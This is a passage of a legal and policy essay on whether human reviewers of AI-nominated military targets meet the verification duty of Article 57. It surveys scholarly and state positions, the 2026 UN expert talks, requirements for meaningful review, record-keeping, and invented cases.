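The time reviewers spend on each file is a poor substitute for the rate at which they catch errors. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study averaged about 55 seconds per item, whether the suggestion was right or wrong and whether or not they judged it correctly. Participants who took longer overall caught somewhat more errors, once the researchers adjusted for other factors. A longer average review time is therefore mildly encouraging at best, and similar times on good and bad files don't prove that reviewers aren't reading them.

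| What the records show | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approved each name in 20 seconds | They did not read a long file in that time | Whether an analyst had checked it earlier |
| Reviewers kept each file open for 20 minutes | They had time to check | Whether they read it or knew what to look for |
| Reviewers opened the original calls | They had access to the evidence | Whether they understood it and could reject the name |
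| Reviewers rejected 1% when 10% were false | They missed at least nine errors in ten | Whether the cause was bias, missing information or an order |
| Reviewers rejected 10% when 10% were false | They did not approve everything | Whether they rejected the right names |

To find out why reviewers catch few errors, a commander can repeat the test with similar files and the same reviewers, but without a quota and with a clear instruction to investigate doubts. If they then catch 80 per cent of the errors instead of 30, they were already able to find them, and the commander should change the quota or the instructions. If they still catch 30 per cent, the commander can give them another source of information and test them again. If they still miss errors that the new source plainly reveals, they probably need to be trained better or replaced.

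## Deciding whether a review met the legal standard

If human reviewers miss most false nominations, a force might ask whether the law requires a human to check targets at all. Article 57 places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it does not explicitly require a person to carry out each check. Lawyers disagree about what this omission implies.

### Whether the verifier must be human

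Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify who or what must perform it. He is writing about autonomous weapons, but his argument also covers software that only nominates targets. He writes that states agree the law of armed conflict applies to such weapons but have never agreed that it requires human judgement in selecting targets. The analysis must establish whether the target is a military objective, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether anything has changed since the decision. If a machine can do this well enough, Jensen sees no other rule that it would break. He would hold it to the "best application possible" of the law rather than the "best application humanly possible".

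Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, took a similar position in a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes. He said human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

The ICRC draws the opposite conclusion from the same treaty. In a 2019 paper, it held that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must themselves make judgements that fit the context. It expressly applied this requirement to decision-support systems, whose "design and use must enable combatants to make these judgements". On this view, a screen that gives the reviewer no basis for judgement is defective even when the nomination is correct.

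In a 2016 briefing for diplomats, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in any substantive sense.

Merel Ekelhof, another scholar of military technology, answered with the case of a fighter pilot who attacks in bad weather and can't see the target. He has gathered no intelligence about it and done no legal analysis. He relies on the targeting cell that approved it, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance. Jensen notes that such attacks happen all the time. Ekelhof concludes that control in modern armed forces is spread over many people, so looking only at the last one is misleading. Her example works because the targeting cell had verified the target. If the cell had also accepted whatever a computer proposed, the pilot would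 be relying on a verification that never took place.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, raises a harder problem for Jensen. The law of targeting uses imprecise terms, perhaps deliberately, so that people can take account of context and others can contest their decisions later. Software that learns from examples needs precise labels, which are hard to derive from such terms. Somebody can label whether a phone was in a building, because there is a right answer, but it is much less clear how to label whether killing a fighter was worth the expected harm to his neighbours. Jensen replies that states may not use a system that cannot apply the rules, whatever the reason it cannot.

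Jensen is probably right that the text does not require a human to make every check. The drafters assumed that humans would verify targets, but this is weak evidence that the text requires it, because nobody in the 1970s was proposing an alternative. People can delegate the checking, but they still bear the duty because the text imposes it on them.

This dispute matters less for machine nominations than it might seem. On the ICRC's reading, a reviewer who accepts a name without forming a judgement has not verified it. On Jensen's reading, that acceptance has no legal value, and the force must show that the software and the rest of the process did everything feasible. A score calculated from last year's phone records would not show this. His standard could even add to the force's burden, because the force would have to use its software if the software found outdated records better than staff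 did. Wolf takes a middle position. He considers human oversight essential but argues that the operator cannot take some of the necessary precautions.

### What states have accepted

The main American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, was updated in 2023 and requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas points out that the directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. It also applies only to weapon systems, and a program that only lists names is not obviously one. Pentagon guidelines from 2020 apply nearly the same phrase to the use of AI in general, including decision-support systems, but do not make it more precise.

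The directive may soon change. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the governance framework "absolutely needs updating". His examples were mine-hunting and missile interceptors, so the update may not change how people nominated as targets are reviewed.

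The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and calls for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. It is not legally binding and does not define an adequate review.

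At the United Nations, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has worked on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". Software that shows names to a reviewer cannot attack anything, so this description appears to exclude it.

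The group adopted its final text by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded beforehand that the description depends on what a system "is capable of" and not on its purpose. The description would therefore seem to cover a system that could nominate targets and fire by itself, even if the force had set it to wait for approval, but not a database that feeds names to ordinary aircraft, even if officers accepted every name it produced.

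States also weakened the text in ways that matter for judging reviews. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Investigators need explainability and traceability to reconstruct a decision. During the talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked states to apply the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The adopted wording appears to be "control and human judgment", so a state could argue that a machine may supply the control.

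Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgement. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard. Russia said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

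The treaty's parties met again in November 2026 and gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* gives 2028 as the target date. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. It also urged them to act on a UN General Assembly committee resolution from the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. As of December 2026, states have not agreed on a binding text, and the draft elements largely leave out the software that nominates targets for people to approve.

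| Instrument | Legal force | Does it reach software that only nominates? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Binds parties, and largely reflects custom | Yes, because it applies to any attack |
| Directive 3000.09 | American policy | Not clearly |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | None | Yes |
| UN experts' elements of September 2026 | None | Apparently not, unless the system can also engage targets |

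Of these instruments, only Article 57 both binds states internationally and plainly covers a nominated target. Whether a review was adequate therefore depends mainly on the article's general wording, adopted in 1977.

### The Pentagon's assurance that humans decide

US defence secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring of 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions." A Pentagon official added that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool.

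Oliverio reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 argued in reply that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control. The notice for the hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, policy institutes and a university. It does not list any of them as a serving officer, so their testimony is better evidence of what approval can prove than of what American reviewers do.

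Hegseth's statement and the witnesses' objection can both be right. The statement identifies who takes the final decision, and no published evidence contradicts it. The witnesses object that this person may have had no basis for deciding otherwise. Ney, speaking as the Pentagon's general counsel, argued that human control has no value in itself. If so, Hegseth's assurance is weaker still, because a human decision cannot by itself show that the force complied with the law.

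The pace of the Iran campaign also doesn't show whether the reviews met the legal standard. An essay in War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, but this assumes that one team takes all the decisions in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly 29 minutes for each. To support its assurance, the Pentagon would have to publish how many teams there were, what they examined and how often they rejected a target.

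### What a meaningful review needs

A review needs at least five things: current information, a reviewer who can understand it, enough time to examine it, evidence beyond what the software has already used, and the ability to stop or delay the strike. A skilled analyst who spends an hour on a ten-year-old file learns only what a building was ten years ago. He learns nothing from today's intercepted calls if he doesn't speak the language, or if he has only 20 seconds for a 40-minute recording. If he has enough time but only the calls that the software has already used, he may be unable to tell a militant from the militant's brother. Discovering that the man is the brother saves him only if the analyst can stop or delay the strike.

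These five requirements do not all have the same legal standing.

| Requirement | What follows from the treaty | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, current information | The attacker must verify the target's status in the circumstances at the time | A fixed maximum age for records |
| Competence | Planners cannot verify through people unable to understand the evidence | A particular course, rank or certificate |
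| Time matched to the doubt | Feasible checks must continue while real doubt remains | A minimum number of minutes |
| A source independent of the machine | Needed where it is feasible and the machine's data cannot resolve the doubt | Two independent sources for every target |
| Power to reject or delay | Somebody must be able to cancel or suspend the attack | A veto for every reviewer |

The middle column is partly interpretation, because the treaty does not explicitly mention competence or independent sources. On competence, Jensen quotes the ICRC's commentary, which concludes that the high command must train its personnel well enough for even low-ranking soldiers to act correctly. The UN experts' draft of December 2025 recommends training, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias, but it is about autonomous weapons and mostly uses "should".

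Independence is the most debatable of the five because some targets need no second source. A reviewer who watches film of a truck firing rockets has verified the target, even though the software analysed the same film. When software has nominated a man because of his contacts, an outside source may be the only check that could change the result, and the attacker then needs a reason for not using one.

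The power to stop an attack has the firmest legal basis, in Article 57(2)(b). Even Jensen holds that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from its own sensors. It would be odd to require less of a process that relies on a human reviewer.

Several people can satisfy the five requirements between them. An analyst may know the language, an informant's handler may have the independent source, and an approving officer may have the power to refuse. But they have to share what they know. If the analyst's doubt never reaches the officer, the force has not verified the target, even though it had the necessary knowledge and power.

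### Judging the review afterwards

A review is usually judged against what a reasonable commander would have done in the same position. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, writes that this standard developed in the law on proportionality. For verification, the test is whether a reasonable commander, with what he knew or could feasibly have found out, would have stopped checking and attacked. Gary Corn, a former military lawyer, expects the Minab investigation to apply a similar test by examining whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved.

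Much depends on where the missing information was. Suppose a strike kills a man because his phone once belonged to a militant.

| Where the change of owner was known | Does it count against the reviewer? | Does it count against the force? |
|---|---|---|
| On the reviewer's screen | Yes | Yes |
| In an unopened message in the file | Yes, if he had time to open it | Yes, if it set the time too short |
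| In another unit's database that he could not search | Probably not | Yes, if sharing it was feasible |
| Nowhere yet, but an hour of drone video would have shown it | Yes, if he could have asked for it and waited | Yes, if a drone was available |
| Only in a relative's statement after the strike | No | Not for this strike, but it counts for later ones |

A reviewer can therefore act reasonably within a process that the force designed badly. Jensen reads the duty as extending responsibility to higher commanders and to the people who develop, test and approve a system. He also cites the law professor Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative accountability through inquiries, sanctions and reforms within the armed forces. Most crimes require intent, which is often missing when several people each trusted the others, but an administrative inquiry can lead to discipline for a careless officer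 without proof of intent, and to changes in the software or staffing.

Investigators need records made at the time, since people who have learned that they killed a civilian may honestly misremember how sure they were. War on the Rocks describes how an American review of a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. Investigators can question an analyst about an assumption, but to examine a machine's score they need the force to have kept what produced it.

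For a machine nomination, a useful record would contain:

- the screen as the reviewer saw it, including any warnings
- the software version, the cut-off score and a dated list of the inputs
- the sources each person opened, and what they concluded from them
- any doubts, who resolved them and how
- the reason for not waiting, if a further check was available
- the names of those who could have stopped the attack, and until when

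The force should also keep the files of people whom reviewers rejected as targets, and the results of any tests with planted errors. A log with only a name, a time and the word "approved" doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the evidence.

Article 57 does not mention records, so a missing log is not in itself a breach of the duty to verify. But where the army bears the burden of proof, as under the Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 judgment, it may be unable to defend checks it cannot reconstruct. Elsewhere, if staff routinely note a check and the note is missing, an investigator may fairly take that as a sign that they didn't make it.

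### Three invented cases

In some cases, whether a review met the standard depends on whether the law is read strictly or leniently. On the strict reading, an attacker with even slight doubt must look further, and commanders cannot use a pace they set themselves to excuse a short review. On the lenient reading, the attacker may consider every military disadvantage, including slower operations, and may trust colleagues and tested software until something looks wrong.

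| Case | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer spends 20 seconds checking that a scored person is male | Inadequate | Inadequate in ordinary conditions |
| An officer spends 20 seconds confirming a file that two analysts examined that day | Adequate if the officer can see what they checked | Adequate unless something looks wrong |
| An officer approves a building in four minutes from a ten-year-old file | Inadequate | Inadequate if a newer image was available |

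Software gives a man 84 points out of 100, four above the cut-off, and lists him as a junior fighter. A reviewer hears a male voice in a recent call and approves him as a target. Nobody else has opened the file. The voice check cannot establish whether he is a fighter or a civilian, which is the main uncertainty.

Under the lenient reading, the force has one possible defence. It would need evidence that it had recently tested the software on people from the same area, that nominations of junior fighters with similar scores were nearly always right, and that a longer check would have meant losing targets it could not find again. The last claim fails if the man sleeps at the same address every night. Most of the blame may belong to the commander who told reviewers to check only the target's sex, although a reviewer who noticed a reason for doubt and approved the nomination anyway would share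 it.

At 2:10 p.m. an analyst listens to three calls in which a man assigns firing positions to a rocket crew. At 3:25 p.m. a colleague compares the calls with a report from an informant, a source the software never used. Both record what they checked. At 4:00 p.m. the same day, the approving officer reads their notes, sees that nothing has changed and approves the man as a target after 20 seconds.

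This satisfies both readings on the man's status. Someone must still establish where he is at the time of the strike and who is near him. If the officer sees two signatures but no notes, the strict reading would require him to ask what his colleagues had done, whereas the lenient one would let him assume that they had done their work. If both analysts had in fact read only the software's summary, the lenient reading may clear the officer, but the force has still failed to make a feasible check. If a message at 3:50 reports that the phone has a new owner, 20 seconds is too short on either reading unless the notes show that the identification does not depend on the phone.

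A target file lists a building as an army repair workshop. Army vehicles were last observed there ten years ago, and an officer approves the target after four minutes. A satellite image from last week is available in another program and would take ten minutes to find and compare. The building will not move, so even under the lenient reading there is almost no reason to skip that check. Under that reading, the officer might personally be excused if the screen showed yesterday's editing date as the date of the observation, but the people who designed the screen or planned the attack would not be excused if they knew that the dates were misleading.

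Different facts can reverse the result. If a drone films soldiers firing rockets from the yard, this evidence of the building's current use replaces the old label, and four minutes may be ample. The case is harder if cloud has hidden the site for a week, no other source is available, and commanders want to destroy the workshop in a surprise attack at dawn. Under the strict reading, the workshop would come off the list until somebody could see it. A lenient lawyer might allow the strike if the workshop was very valuable and buildings of that kind rarely changed use, but he would need figures for both claims, which a ten-year-old label doesn't provide.
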